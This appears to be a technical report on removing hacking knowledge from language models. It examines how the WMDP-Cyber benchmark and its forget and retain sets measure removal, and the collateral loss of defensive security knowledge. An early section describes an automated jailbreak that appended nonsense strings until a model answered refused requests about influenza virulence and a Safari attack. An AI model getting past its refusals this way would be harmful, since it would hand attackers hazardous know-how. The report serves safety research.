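# Removing hacking knowledge from language models: what WMDP-Cyber experiments show about damage to security and computing knowledge

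## Removing hazardous knowledge from language models and measuring what else is lost

Large language models learn from text, some of which explains how to break into computers or how to make a virus more dangerous. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write that the model should stop showing the knowledge found in a chosen body of text and should perform as well as before on unrelated tasks. The second requirement is hard to check because a model holds far more knowledge than any test covers. It matters a great deal in cybersecurity, where defenders study the same flaws as attackers.

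Researchers often measure the removal of hacking knowledge with WMDP-Cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. It is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which also covers biology and chemistry.

### Unlearning, refusing and filtering

Developers usually guard against misuse with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a user may still extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on Yi-34B, an openly available model. The model refused to explain how to make influenza more virulent or to help attack Apple's Safari browser. An automated search then tried attaching strings of nonsense to each request, and within 50 steps the model began to answer.

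The team ran the same search after applying Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), their own removal method, which scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. This time, 2,500 search steps produced only gibberish. Two requests are weak evidence, but they illustrate the added protection unlearning is supposed to provide if a jailbreak succeeds, because the model should no longer have the hazardous knowledge.

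A developer could also leave hazardous text out of the training data, but that doesn't help with a model that has already been trained. Unlearning starts from the finished model and needs little computation compared with training. Li and colleagues tried unlearning runs of 150 to 500 batches of text.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for its older meaning, which comes from requests to delete personal data. In that sense, a developer starts with a training set *D* and a precisely listed part of it, *F*, and must produce a model that nobody could tell apart from one trained on *D* without *F*. Work on WMDP does not attempt this. Researchers don't list the training documents from which the model learned to hack, or train the comparison model. They measure success by a lower score on hazardous questions, which Yoon and colleagues call capability suppression.

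The objection is fair, and the evidence on removal supports it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) sort results into three levels: the model stops giving the answer under ordinary prompts, the knowledge grows weaker inside the model, or the model becomes equivalent to one that never saw the data. They found no method that reliably reaches the last level. Nearly everyone working with WMDP still uses "unlearning" in the looser sense, and this report does too.

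### Forget sets and retain sets

An unlearning method usually works from two bodies of text. The forget set shows it what to remove, and the retain set shows it what to preserve. In the simplest approach, as Shankar and colleagues set it out, the method looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The formula rewards good prediction on the retain set and bad prediction on the forget set, and λ sets the balance between them. A higher λ makes the model forget more thoroughly but usually damages more of its other knowledge. RMU also has one term for forgetting and one for retaining, but it acts on the model's internal activations rather than its predictions.

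The forget set is only a sample of the knowledge to be removed. *LACUNA* (2026) therefore includes generalisation in its criteria for success, which means the effect should extend to similar prompts not used in training. Its criteria also include effectiveness on the forget set itself, preserved usefulness, and needing fewer resources than retraining. WMDP mostly tests generalisation, because the method trains on passages about biology or hacking and the researchers keep the exam questions out of the training data.

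Researchers can list roughly what a model should forget, but they can't list everything it should keep, because that includes all its other knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) concludes from this that the retain set in effect determines where forgetting stops. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as their retain set, which did not mark introductory computer security as worth keeping. They acknowledge that RMU could not determine the boundary from that text.

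### WMDP and the idea of a proxy question

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released the WMDP question set in March 2024 together with academics and technical consultants. TIME reported that more than 20 outside experts took part. The questions cost over $200,000 to develop. The first release had 4,157 questions and the revised release has 3,668: 1,273 in biosecurity (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Li and colleagues intended the set both to measure hazardous knowledge in models and to give researchers a common target for removing it.

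Tests of hazardous capabilities existed before then, but AI developers kept them mostly to themselves. Each laboratory built its own, largely by hand, around a few specific scenarios, such as whether a model could hack well enough to copy its own weights to another machine. The developers had a good reason for secrecy, since a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, but secrecy also left outside researchers with nothing to work with.

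Proxy questions were the way around this. A proxy question tests publishable knowledge that lies close to the dangerous knowledge, or that someone needs before reaching it. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and a question can cover one of those components without describing a weapon. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard:

| Level | Biology | Cybersecurity | What unlearning should do |
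|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Mitochondria supply the cell's energy | Ransomware is a type of malware | Keep it |
| Precursor knowledge | Expert virology; reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses) | Reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates); groundwork for finding vulnerabilities | Test it and remove it |
| Dangerous capability | Instructions for a smallpox weapon | The ability to attack a power grid | Remove it by way of the precursors |

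The scheme assumes that removing the knowledge in the middle row also removes the knowledge in the bottom row. Li and colleagues checked this for biology using 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on these questions as on WMDP-Bio, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues report no such check for cybersecurity, where the link between proxy and hazardous knowledge depends on expert judgement. At least two experts from different organisations reviewed every question.

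A low score is also easier to interpret than a high one. A model that cannot answer the questions probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but one that answers them well may still be unable to combine what it knows into an attack.

Removing the knowledge in the middle row also risks damage, because many people use it in legitimate jobs. Malware analysts, for example, do reverse engineering every day. Li and colleagues were unsure that the benefit of removing chemistry knowledge outweighed the harm to the model's general abilities, so they published the chemistry questions as a measuring tool and ran their unlearning experiments only on biology and cybersecurity.

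### Reading the scores

Every WMDP question has four answer choices. The researchers take the model's most probable letter as its answer and calculate the percentage correct. Random guessing gets 25%, so completely removing the hazardous knowledge should lower a model's score to about 25%.

Scores are more informative when compared with chance. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 63.7% of WMDP-Bio questions and 44.0% of WMDP-Cyber questions correctly, which is 38.7 and 19.0 points above chance. A method that reduced both scores to chance would therefore lower the biology score by about twice as many points, so a bigger fall in biology does not by itself mean that a method works better there.

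A score of 25%, which is chance, may be too low a target for WMDP-Cyber. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) includes a manual check of 128 of its questions. The reviewers judged 20 of them harmless, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. The model in that study initially scored 58%. If it dropped to chance on the 108 hazardous questions and still scored 58% on the harmless ones, its overall score would be (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128, or about 30%. Lowering the score further would mean removing harmless knowledge.

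Collateral damage is the accuracy a model loses on knowledge it was meant to keep. Researchers mostly measure it with MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Its questions come from practice exams and other free sources and cover 57 subjects, again with four choices per question. Li and colleagues picked two subjects near each target. For biology, they used virology, which is very close to the hazardous material, and college biology, which is further off. For cybersecurity, the closer subject is computer security, which covers cryptography, malware, side channels (secrets leaking through clues such as timing) and fuzzing (feeding a program random input to make it fail). The more distant one is college computer science, which includes topics such as algorithms and recursion.

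The overall MMLU average can hide a large loss in one subject, so each subject's score matters. The test has 14,079 questions, and some subjects have only about a hundred. If a model gets 20 more questions wrong in one subject and the rest of its results stay the same, the average over all questions drops by only about 0.14 percentage points. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement that shares its title with the paper, the Center for AI Safety wrote that an early version of RMU left MMLU accuracy "nearly untouched". That was a reasonable description of the average, but Li and colleagues also reported RMU's results by subject. They found steep losses in virology and computer security, which they called a sign of removing too much. Pooling is still common. For example, *ICCU* (2026) uses a single score over all 57 subjects to detect collateral damage.

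Subject scores are also noisy. On a hundred questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a drop of two or three points in computer security could easily be luck, though a drop of twenty would be too large to be luck.

### Separation and entanglement

The buffer overflow is one of the oldest kinds of software flaw. A program sets aside a fixed block of memory, called a buffer, for some input. If the programmer forgot to check the input's length, an input that is too long overwrites the memory next to the buffer. An attacker who understands this can craft an input that makes the program run the attacker's instructions. A defender needs exactly the same knowledge to spot the missing check and repair it.

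Two kinds of knowledge in a model are entangled when they depend on the same facts, skills or internal features. When entanglement is strong, removing one kind harms the other. Researchers hope instead for separation, where accuracy falls a long way on the targeted questions but holds on related subjects. MMLU's sample question for computer security shows how close knowledge of defence can be to knowledge of attack. The question is why anti-virus software would have missed an attack using Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read beyond the end of a buffer. The answer is that the attack steals secrets without injecting any code, which a model can hardly know without some grasp of how the attack works.

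How much removing one subject damages related knowledge varies between subjects, even with the same model and method. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove whole school subjects, rather than weapons knowledge, from Zephyr-7B. Removing economics lowered accuracy in economics from 60.2% to 27.3%, but accuracy in the related subject of econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. Removing law lowered accuracy in law from 56.7% to 27.8%, and accuracy in jurisprudence also fell sharply, from 71.3% to 37.0%.

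Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether entanglement causes such damage or merely tends to accompany it. They trained six small models on Wikipedia. For a share of training that varied between models, they let biology articles change only a small reserved group of weights, which left biology less entangled with the models' other knowledge. They then removed biology from all six. Under two removal methods, one of them RMU, the least entangled models suffered about a quarter as much damage as the most entangled one for the same amount of forgetting. Under a third method, the most entangled model suffered only 1.3 times as much damage as the least entangled ones, and the error ranges overlapped. Closely related topics such as medicine and chemistry took more damage than remote ones. The models were tiny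 by current standards and the training may have changed more than entanglement, but this is the best causal evidence available. It covers only biology, so it doesn't show whether hacking knowledge is more entangled than hazardous biology.

### Does hacking knowledge cost more to remove?

Li and colleagues suspected that removing hacking knowledge would also damage a model's knowledge of defence, because they thought most cybersecurity knowledge serves both purposes. Biology has some mainly offensive areas, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, which a model could lose without becoming much worse at helping to develop vaccines. They concluded that WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber were both useful for measuring hazardous knowledge, but that WMDP-Bio might be the most useful for reducing risk through unlearning.

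The contrast between the two fields is plausible but not obvious, because both contain dual-use knowledge, which serves both harmful and beneficial purposes. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how checking a software patch shares its foundations with finding new ways to attack, and how modelling a vaccine shares them with making a virus spread more easily. Whether the contrast holds depends on how much of each field is dual-use, and on how far the questions and the forget set extend into that part.

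If removal does more damage in cybersecurity, much of the harm falls on defenders. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new settings. Li and colleagues propose to reduce this harm by giving the public the unlearned model and vetted security professionals the original, but defenders who aren't vetted would still have only the unlearned model.

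The comparison also depends on how damage is measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that unlearning lowers accuracy from 85% to 45% in computer security and from 55% to 25% in virology. Computer security has lost more points, 40 against 30, but virology has fallen to chance, while computer security has kept a third of its above-chance score. One could also divide the damage by the amount of hazardous knowledge removed. This makes cyber unlearning look worse, because WMDP-Cyber's starting score is lower and there is less to remove. These measures also disagree on real results, and the disagreements change with the unlearning method and forget set.

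## What the WMDP-Cyber questions ask

Li and colleagues organised WMDP-Cyber around four stages of a cyberattack: reconnaissance, weaponization, exploitation and post-exploitation. The stages follow earlier descriptions of cyberattacks, including the "kill chain" that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published in 2011. For each stage, the team considered how a language model might help an attacker and wrote questions about the knowledge involved. They tried to ask mainly about offensive knowledge, so that unlearning would not affect defensive knowledge.

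### From reconnaissance to post-exploitation

In reconnaissance, an attacker collects information about the target. Much of it is public, and attackers find it with ordinary search engines or Shodan, which indexes devices connected to the internet. The reconnaissance questions cover basic concepts and some techniques for finding information.

The next stage is weaponization, which in WMDP includes finding vulnerabilities. The attacker looks for a flaw in the target's software and writes an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Li and colleagues consider this usually the hardest part of an attack. Against a valuable target, it takes considerable skill and sometimes years of work, but once someone has packaged the exploit into a ready-made tool, people with much less skill can use it. Li and colleagues also thought language models might help a great deal here, because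 a model with access to tools can sift through large amounts of disorganised data. They therefore concentrated their questions on this stage.

During exploitation, the attacker launches the exploit to deliver a payload, which might be hidden software or code that crashes the machine. In post-exploitation, the attacker tries to keep control of the machine undetected, often through a covert connection to a remote server. Questions about these two stages mostly concern well-known toolkits, such as Metasploit for exploitation and Cobalt Strike for post-exploitation. Security firms also use these toolkits for authorised break-in tests.

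The 1,987 questions in the revised release divide as follows:

| Category | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 | 13.6% |
| Reconnaissance | 20 | 1.0% |
| Weaponization: assembly review | 283 | 14.2% |
| Weaponization: function review | 300 | 15.1% |
| Weaponization: packet dissection | 298 | 15.0% |
| Weaponization: other | 361 | 18.2% |
| Exploitation | 272 | 13.7% |
| Post-exploitation | 182 | 9.2% |

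Li and colleagues give no figure for assembly review, but the other categories add up to 1,704, which leaves 283.

Weaponization accounts for 1,242 questions, or 62.5%, so the overall score mostly measures this stage. Reconnaissance has only 20 questions, so a model that fell from a perfect score to chance on them would lose only about 0.75 percentage points overall.

### Reading code and packets

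In the assembly review, function review and packet dissection questions, which make up 881 questions or about 44% of the set, the model has to interpret material it is given. The invented examples below show what this involves, though they are much simpler than real security work.

Assembly language is a readable form of the instructions that a processor carries out. Reverse engineers study it when they have a finished program but not the code its programmers wrote. An assembly question might show three instructions that put 3 in a storage slot, add the slot's value to itself, and then add 1. The slot now holds 7. Getting that answer requires knowledge of what each instruction does and keeping track of the value as it changes.

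A function review question shows source code, such as a function with a 16-character buffer and a loop that writes to positions 0 through 16. The loop writes 17 characters, so the last one lands outside the buffer. A programmer looking for an ordinary bug would need to notice the same error.

Data travels across a network in small units called packets. A question might show a packet's raw bytes and ask what one of them means. An Internet Protocol version 4 packet often begins with the hexadecimal byte 45. The 4 is the version number and the 5 is the header length in four-byte units, so the header is 20 bytes long. Network engineers read packets this way to find out why a connection has failed.

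Other weaponization questions rely more on recall. In their jailbreak experiment, Li and colleagues used a reworded WMDP-Cyber question about clearing part of an object's memory in Safari. The question included no code to analyse, so the model had to know the technique already.

This mixture makes the overall score hard to interpret. A model that had lost its knowledge of every hacking tool might still read a short function correctly. Suppose a model starts at 44% in every category and unlearning reduces everything except code and packet reading to chance. Its overall score would be about 33%. If only code and packet reading fell to chance, the score would be about 36%. The second model would be much less useful to an ordinary programmer, although the scores differ by only about three points. Li and colleagues report one accuracy for the whole set, so readers cannot tell which of these outcomes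 occurred.

The prompt format probably makes the reading exercises harder. The prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model must pick a letter at once, without writing out its working as a person tracing a long function would. If Zephyr-7B were only guessing on the 881 reading questions, it would need about 59% on the rest to reach its overall 44.0%, which is close to its biology score of 63.7%. This calculation only illustrates what might lie behind the total, but it shows that a low WMDP-Cyber score need not mean that a model knows little about hacking tools and techniques.

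### Biology questions depend more on facts

WMDP-Bio also follows the steps an attacker would take, from choosing a biological agent to designing, building and testing it. Its subjects include past bioweapons programmes, published research on making pathogens more dangerous, methods for reconstructing viruses and laboratory tests of a virus's properties. One sample question asks which of four mutations often appears when poliovirus adapts to growing in cell culture. A reader has to know the answer already, because it can't be worked out from the question.

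Li and colleagues drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers, which models had probably seen in training. They warn that memorised facts may therefore be over-represented. A model could recognise the right answer without understanding the biology. That may make WMDP-Bio scores easier to reduce, since a method would only have to disrupt recall of particular facts. To reduce WMDP-Cyber scores to chance, a method must also make the model fail at reading code and packets.

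The contrast is only partial, because many of the 745 cyber questions on background, reconnaissance, exploitation and post-exploitation also test facts, such as what a certain tool does. An unlearning method's effect on either set also depends on whether the forget set resembles the questions.

Experts flagged any question they considered too sensitive, and the team dropped it. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields for sensitive information. WMDP-Cyber did not get this extra check, which suggests that the team saw less danger in publishing the cyber questions.

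### The two releases

Published WMDP results come from two different sets of questions. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the revised release has 3,668. Li and colleagues used the first release with Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), the first version of their removal method, and the revised release with RMU, so the scores they report for CUT come from the older questions. Two charts in the revised paper still use the first release. One compares removal methods over a range of settings, and the other shows a model regaining its WMDP-Cyber accuracy after further training on hacking text.

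The same models score differently on the two releases, even before any unlearning:

| Model | Cyber, first release | Cyber, revised | Biology, first release | Biology, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 42.9% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| Yi-34B | 45.8% | 49.7% | 76.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

Small changes in the testing setup may explain part of this, because the scores of Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B also moved by 0.3 or 0.4 points on the full MMLU, whose questions had not changed. But Yi-34B's rise of 3.9 points on WMDP-Cyber is much larger and probably comes mostly from the revision of the questions. That rise is about a sixth of the gap between chance and the model's score on the revised release. Anyone who compared a "before" score from one release with an "after" score from the other could therefore greatly misjudge how much a model had forgotten.

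### Starting scores and room to fall

Zephyr-7B's 19 points of room to fall in cybersecurity are only about half of what it has in biology. GPT-4, a much stronger model that Li and colleagues tested for comparison but did not unlearn, has a similar gap, starting 30.3 points above chance in cybersecurity and 57.2 in biology. The difference is easier to grasp with a simple model of guessing. Suppose a language model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy *p* is then

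$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p - 0.25}{0.75}$$

By this calculation, Zephyr-7B can answer about 25% of the cyber questions and 52% of the biology questions without guessing. For GPT-4, the figures are 40% and 76%. These estimates are rough because a model with partial knowledge can often rule out one or two choices and guess among the rest.

Zephyr-7B's low starting score limits what an unlearning experiment can show. The model apparently lacks the knowledge to answer roughly three quarters of the cyber questions, so unlearning has little to remove there. Even if its score falls to chance, the experiment can't show whether the method could remove that knowledge from a model that had it.

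Partial forgetting is also harder to detect. If a method removed half of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy on the cyber questions, the model's score would fall by only 9.5 points, so unrelated influences on the score would matter more. Li and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to prompt layout, and they used a standard testing program to keep it constant. If another team's layout shifted a score by three points, that would be about 16% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy in cybersecurity and 8% in biology.

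Chance variation matters less for WMDP-Cyber than for the small MMLU subjects. With 1,987 questions, the standard error on a score of 44% is only about 1.1 points. A drop of 9.5 points would clearly be more than chance, though it would be hard to tell which knowledge the model had lost.

### Scores of newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 have much more room to fall. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published scores on both sets in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Under its newer name, the company added results for two more versions in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The table sets them beside the older models, with scores on the revised release for the first four:

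| Model | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Biology's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% | 63.7% | 19.7 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% | 75.3% | 25.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% | 74.8% | 22.8 |
| GPT-4 | 55.3% | 82.2% | 26.9 |
| Grok 4 | 79% | 87% | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 84% | 87% | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 91% | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 83.2% | 90.9% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.1% | 90.0% | −0.1 |

Older models scored much higher in biology than in cybersecurity, but that gap has nearly disappeared. Grok 4.6 scores about 65 points above chance in both fields, which shows that cybersecurity scores have little room to fall only when the questions are used on weaker models. Zephyr-7B either lacked most of the knowledge that WMDP-Cyber tests or couldn't apply it when it had to answer immediately.

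The newer scores are not strictly comparable with the older ones because Grok 4 and the tested version of Grok 4.1 reason through a problem before answering. They can trace a function line by line or count bytes in a packet, so some of the improvement in cybersecurity may come from better reasoning rather than more knowledge of hacking. This would also fit the smaller improvement in biology, where reasoning helps less if the model doesn't know the fact. The explanation is untested because xAI doesn't break the scores down by category.

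A higher score also does not necessarily mean more skill at carrying out attacks. Grok 4.1 scored five points higher than Grok 4 on WMDP-Cyber but solved slightly fewer practical hacking challenges. xAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do, and the tests did not involve unlearning. The results show only that a removal experiment on a model this strong would have far more to measure.

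For biology, xAI also lists a human baseline of 61%, which Zephyr-7B slightly exceeds, but cautions that such baselines probably underestimate experts working in their own specialities. It lists no human baseline for WMDP-Cyber, so it is hard to judge whether 44% is a poor score or what a competent security professional would get without looking anything up.

### Harmless questions and the accuracy floor

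Some WMDP-Cyber questions have little to do with attacks. This is partly because, as xAI writes in its account of Grok 4, topics that help only attackers are much harder to find in cybersecurity than in biology or chemistry. xAI says its cyber tests therefore also measure many abilities that are useful for defence and other beneficial work.

The 20 harmless questions that Eric Easley and Sebastian Farquhar found for *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* make up 15.6% of their sample. Besides the question about file permissions, their examples include one about running a job in the background and one about compressing files, both everyday tasks for anyone who uses a command line. If the sample is typical, the full set contains about 310 such questions.

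Their estimate of the ideal final score can be adapted to other models and assumptions. If *h* is the share of harmless questions and *b* is the model's accuracy on them, the ideal final score is

$$0.25\,(1-h) + b\,h$$

To get their floor of about 30%, they assume that Gemma 2 9B, the small open Google model they used, does no better on the harmless questions than on the full set, where it scored 58%. They call this conservative because the harmless questions tend to be more basic, and Gemma answered all three of their examples correctly. If Gemma got every harmless question right, the ideal final score would be about 37%, which is also the score their own method produced.

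The range from 30% to 37% should be wider, because 128 questions are a small sample. The true share of harmless questions could plausibly be between about 10% and 23%. Gemma's ideal score would then be between roughly 28% and 42%, depending also on how well it does on the harmless questions.

For Zephyr-7B, the correction takes away much of an already small possible drop in score. Because 15.6% of the questions are harmless, the model's ideal score after unlearning is 28% if it did no better on them than on the rest before unlearning, and 37% if it got them all right. Its original score was 44.0%, so there are between 7 and 16 points of hazardous knowledge to remove, instead of 19. Easley and Farquhar did not examine WMDP-Bio, so their study provides no matching correction for biology.

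The floor also depends on what counts as harmless. About 44% of WMDP-Cyber questions are exercises in reading code or packets, but Easley and Farquhar judged fewer than 16% of their sample harmless. Unless the sample was very unusual, they must have counted most of the reading exercises as dangerous. That is defensible, because finding vulnerabilities depends on this skill, and Li and colleagues include reverse engineering in the knowledge to remove. Someone who saw the reading exercises as ordinary programming would set a much higher floor. If Gemma kept 58% accuracy on them and fell to chance on everything else, it would still score about 40%.

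## The text used to define hacking knowledge

The forget set largely determines what an unlearning method treats as hacking. Li and colleagues assembled the cyber forget set in two automatic steps, first a keyword search and then a rating by a language model. They used both steps to find attack techniques and did not check in either one whether defenders need the same material.

### Searching GitHub and rating the passages

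Li and colleagues used about twenty phrases to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documentation. Some of the phrases describe things that mainly attackers do, such as "evading detection", "firewall bypass" and "data exfiltration" (smuggling data out of a network).

Other terms also describe everyday defensive work. Dynamic analysis means running a program to observe its behaviour, which is how malware analysts find out what a suspicious file does. Software companies use fuzzing to find flaws before attackers do. Network administrators trace faults by network sniffing, which means recording the traffic on a network. A "red team" is usually a group that attacks an organisation, with its permission, to test its defences.

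The phrases also match the questions only loosely. Five of them concern hardware, including "firmware extraction" (copying the software built into a device) and "voltage glitching" (disturbing a chip's power supply to cause an error), but none of the eight question categories is devoted to hardware. The questions also cover assembly language and Metasploit, which no phrase mentions.

In the second step, the open model Mixtral-8x7B rated each passage from 0 (no technical content on offensive practices) to 10 (very detailed content). Li and colleagues kept passages rated 9 or above. They instructed the model to look for enough detail to carry out an attack, and to mark down textbooks, lists of resources and code that lacked such detail. The filter should therefore keep a working guide to getting past a firewall and drop a chapter on what firewalls do.

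This rule keeps out general explanations, but it does not separate attack from defence. A good fuzzing tutorial contains clear instructions and working code, so it should get a high rating whether its readers want to attack a program or repair it.

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a different unlearning method, describes the resulting forget set as 1,000 documents of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. Its excerpts show how varied the set is. One document covers a memory attack on Android devices, and another gives commands for Empire, a toolkit for controlling machines after a break-in. A third explains how to run a router's firmware on an ordinary computer for security research, which Hu and colleagues call benign.

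Much of the text is also low-quality. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar report that many documents in both the forget set and the retain set look like text copied from GitHub project pages, with at most three meaningful sentences among the menus and buttons. Such documents should not have received a 9 for detailed attack instructions, so the rating step was probably less strict than its wording suggests.

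A single unlearning run uses only a small part of this text. In one later set of RMU experiments, for example, each run had at most 100 steps, with four passages per step and at most 512 tokens per passage. A run therefore used at most about 205,000 tokens, less than 3% of the roughly eight million in the forget set. If the software kept only the opening of each document, much of the training text may have been page headings and menus.

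### The retain set that Li and colleagues did not use

Li and colleagues also built a retain set for computing, again by searching GitHub. The search terms were data structures, databases, computer architecture, operating systems, web development and systems programming. None of them concerns defensive security, so the knowledge marked as worth keeping would have included general computing but not patching, malware analysis or secure programming.

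The biology retain set has a similar gap. Li and colleagues sampled general biology papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They left out every paper in the forget set and used keywords to exclude the topics of the questions. The keyword filter would also have removed papers on harmless virology close to those topics.

Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for RMU instead of either retain set because they found that the method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. They explain that similar text could make the model relearn what it was supposed to lose. RMU's goals of forgetting and retaining also conflict when the two sets are similar.

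A retain set of patching guides, incident reports and lessons in secure programming would best show a method which security knowledge to keep. But that text would closely resemble the forget set, so it would also be the most likely to interfere with the removal. Wikitext avoids this conflict, but it doesn't show the method where to stop. Li and colleagues published their unused retain sets in the hope that later methods could make better use of them.

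### Rewriting the text as questions and answers

Forget and retain texts that differ too much also cause trouble. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, worked with Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model. They had difficulty with the original forget and retain sets and with outside text such as Wikitext, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. They suspect the texts differed in so many irrelevant ways that a method could do well in training by telling the two kinds apart, without changing the model's answers to exam questions.

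A GitHub page full of commands looks very different from an encyclopedia article. A model could learn to produce nonsense whenever its input is laid out like a GitHub page. It would appear to have forgotten the forget set, but it could still answer a plainly worded question about hacking.

Lee and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini Flash write questions and answers from both forget sets, both retain sets and English Wikipedia. The generated text all had the same form, so it differed mainly in subject. After trying several combinations, they used the questions and answers from each subject's forget set as the new forget set. The new retain set was half questions and answers from that subject's retain set and half Wikitext. This gave general computing some protection, unlike Li and colleagues' retain set, which was only Wikitext.

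Easley and Farquhar rewrote the cyber text in a similar way, mainly to clean it. Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated the probability that each document contained anything useful, and they discarded documents that scored below 0.85. The model then wrote three to five questions and answers for each remaining document and removed questions that made no sense without the document. Lee and colleagues thank Easley for advice on cleaning the WMDP text, so the two teams did not reach this approach independently.

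Rewriting reduces noise and differences in style, but it does not change which knowledge counts as attack and which as defence. The example that Lee and colleagues print from their cyber forget set is a question about how address space layout randomization makes it harder to inject malicious code. Address space layout randomization is a standard protection that places parts of a program at unpredictable memory locations. The answer explains why it works, which is useful to anyone who builds or maintains software, yet the method treats this explanation as knowledge to remove.

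The new format also looks more like an exam than a GitHub page does. If WMDP scores fall further with this format, part of the extra drop might therefore come from disrupting how the model answers questions rather than from removing more knowledge.

### How much of the exam the forget set covers

For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the papers that the question writers had used, so the text and the questions share many facts. The cyber forget set came from a separate search for related topics, so it has no such link to the questions. This difference could affect a comparison between the two fields, regardless of the nature of hacking knowledge.

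Hu and colleagues tried to measure the overlap. They took the words of at least seven letters or digits from the correct answer to each question, left out common words, and checked whether any of the rest appeared in the forget set. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions.

Many matches mean little, because the same word can occur in an unrelated passage. Hu and colleagues examined the first five cyber questions that had a match:

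| What the question asks | Matching word | Where the word appears in the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Why a Windows account has only one of two kinds of stored password | special | "Specially", in notes on an Android memory attack |
| What a malicious document macro does | downloads | Web addresses for router firmware |
| Where to put a stack canary, a value that helps detect buffer overflows | address | A check of a network device's hardware address |
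| How to begin setting up a OneDrive connection in Empire | uselistener | Instructions for another type of connection in Empire |
| What a short C program prints | checksum | A warning from a debugging tool |

Only the Empire match was real among the five cases, and its text covers a closely related command rather than the exact answer. Hu and colleagues extrapolated from this result to estimate that the forget set covers about 10% to 15% of the cyber questions.

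That estimate is very loose. One fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, slightly below their range. The estimate also relies on only five cases, and Hu and colleagues took the first five instead of a random sample. Even with a random sample of five, the true share of real matches could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%, so the forget set could cover anywhere from less than 1% to about 33% of the questions.

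The seven-letter rule lets in ordinary words such as "address" but misses shorter technical terms such as "canary", which has six letters. Other documents in the forget set may explain stack canaries, since "exploit mitigation bypass" was one of the search phrases, but the rule would not count the word as a match. Hu and colleagues call 46.1% an upper limit on the share of questions that the text could cover, but the share could be higher because the rule misses such terms.

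The biology figure of 92.9% has weaknesses too. Hu and colleagues did not inspect any of the matches, and long words such as "protein" would turn up in almost any collection of biology papers. The way Li and colleagues chose the papers is better evidence of real overlap than this figure.

Some of the difference also comes from the exercises in reading code and packets, because their answers often depend on details of the material shown. A forget set can contain examples of this skill, but not the output of every possible program.

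### What a large drop in score can mean

Hu and colleagues use the overlap to explain why unlearning methods differ so much on WMDP-Cyber. Their own method, SHRED, finds the least predictable words in each forget document, such as names and commands, and makes the model less likely to produce them, while leaving the more predictable words alone. SHRED lowered Zephyr-7B's cyber score by only about three to five points, except at aggressive settings that badly damaged the model's general knowledge. RMU, which disrupts the model's processing of whole passages, lowered the score by 15.8 points, from 44.0% to 28.2%.

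They conclude that a large drop can come from removing the targeted knowledge or from disrupting the model's abilities more broadly. A rough calculation shows why the second explanation is plausible. Suppose the forget set covers 15% of the questions and Zephyr-7B originally answered all of those correctly. If unlearning affected only those questions and reduced accuracy on them to chance (25%), the total score would fall by 0.15 × 75, or about 11 points. RMU's drop was larger, so under these assumptions RMU must also have affected questions that the forget set did not cover. If the forget set covered 33% of the questions, however, the maximum drop would be about 25 points, and the calculation would no longer rule out narrow removal.

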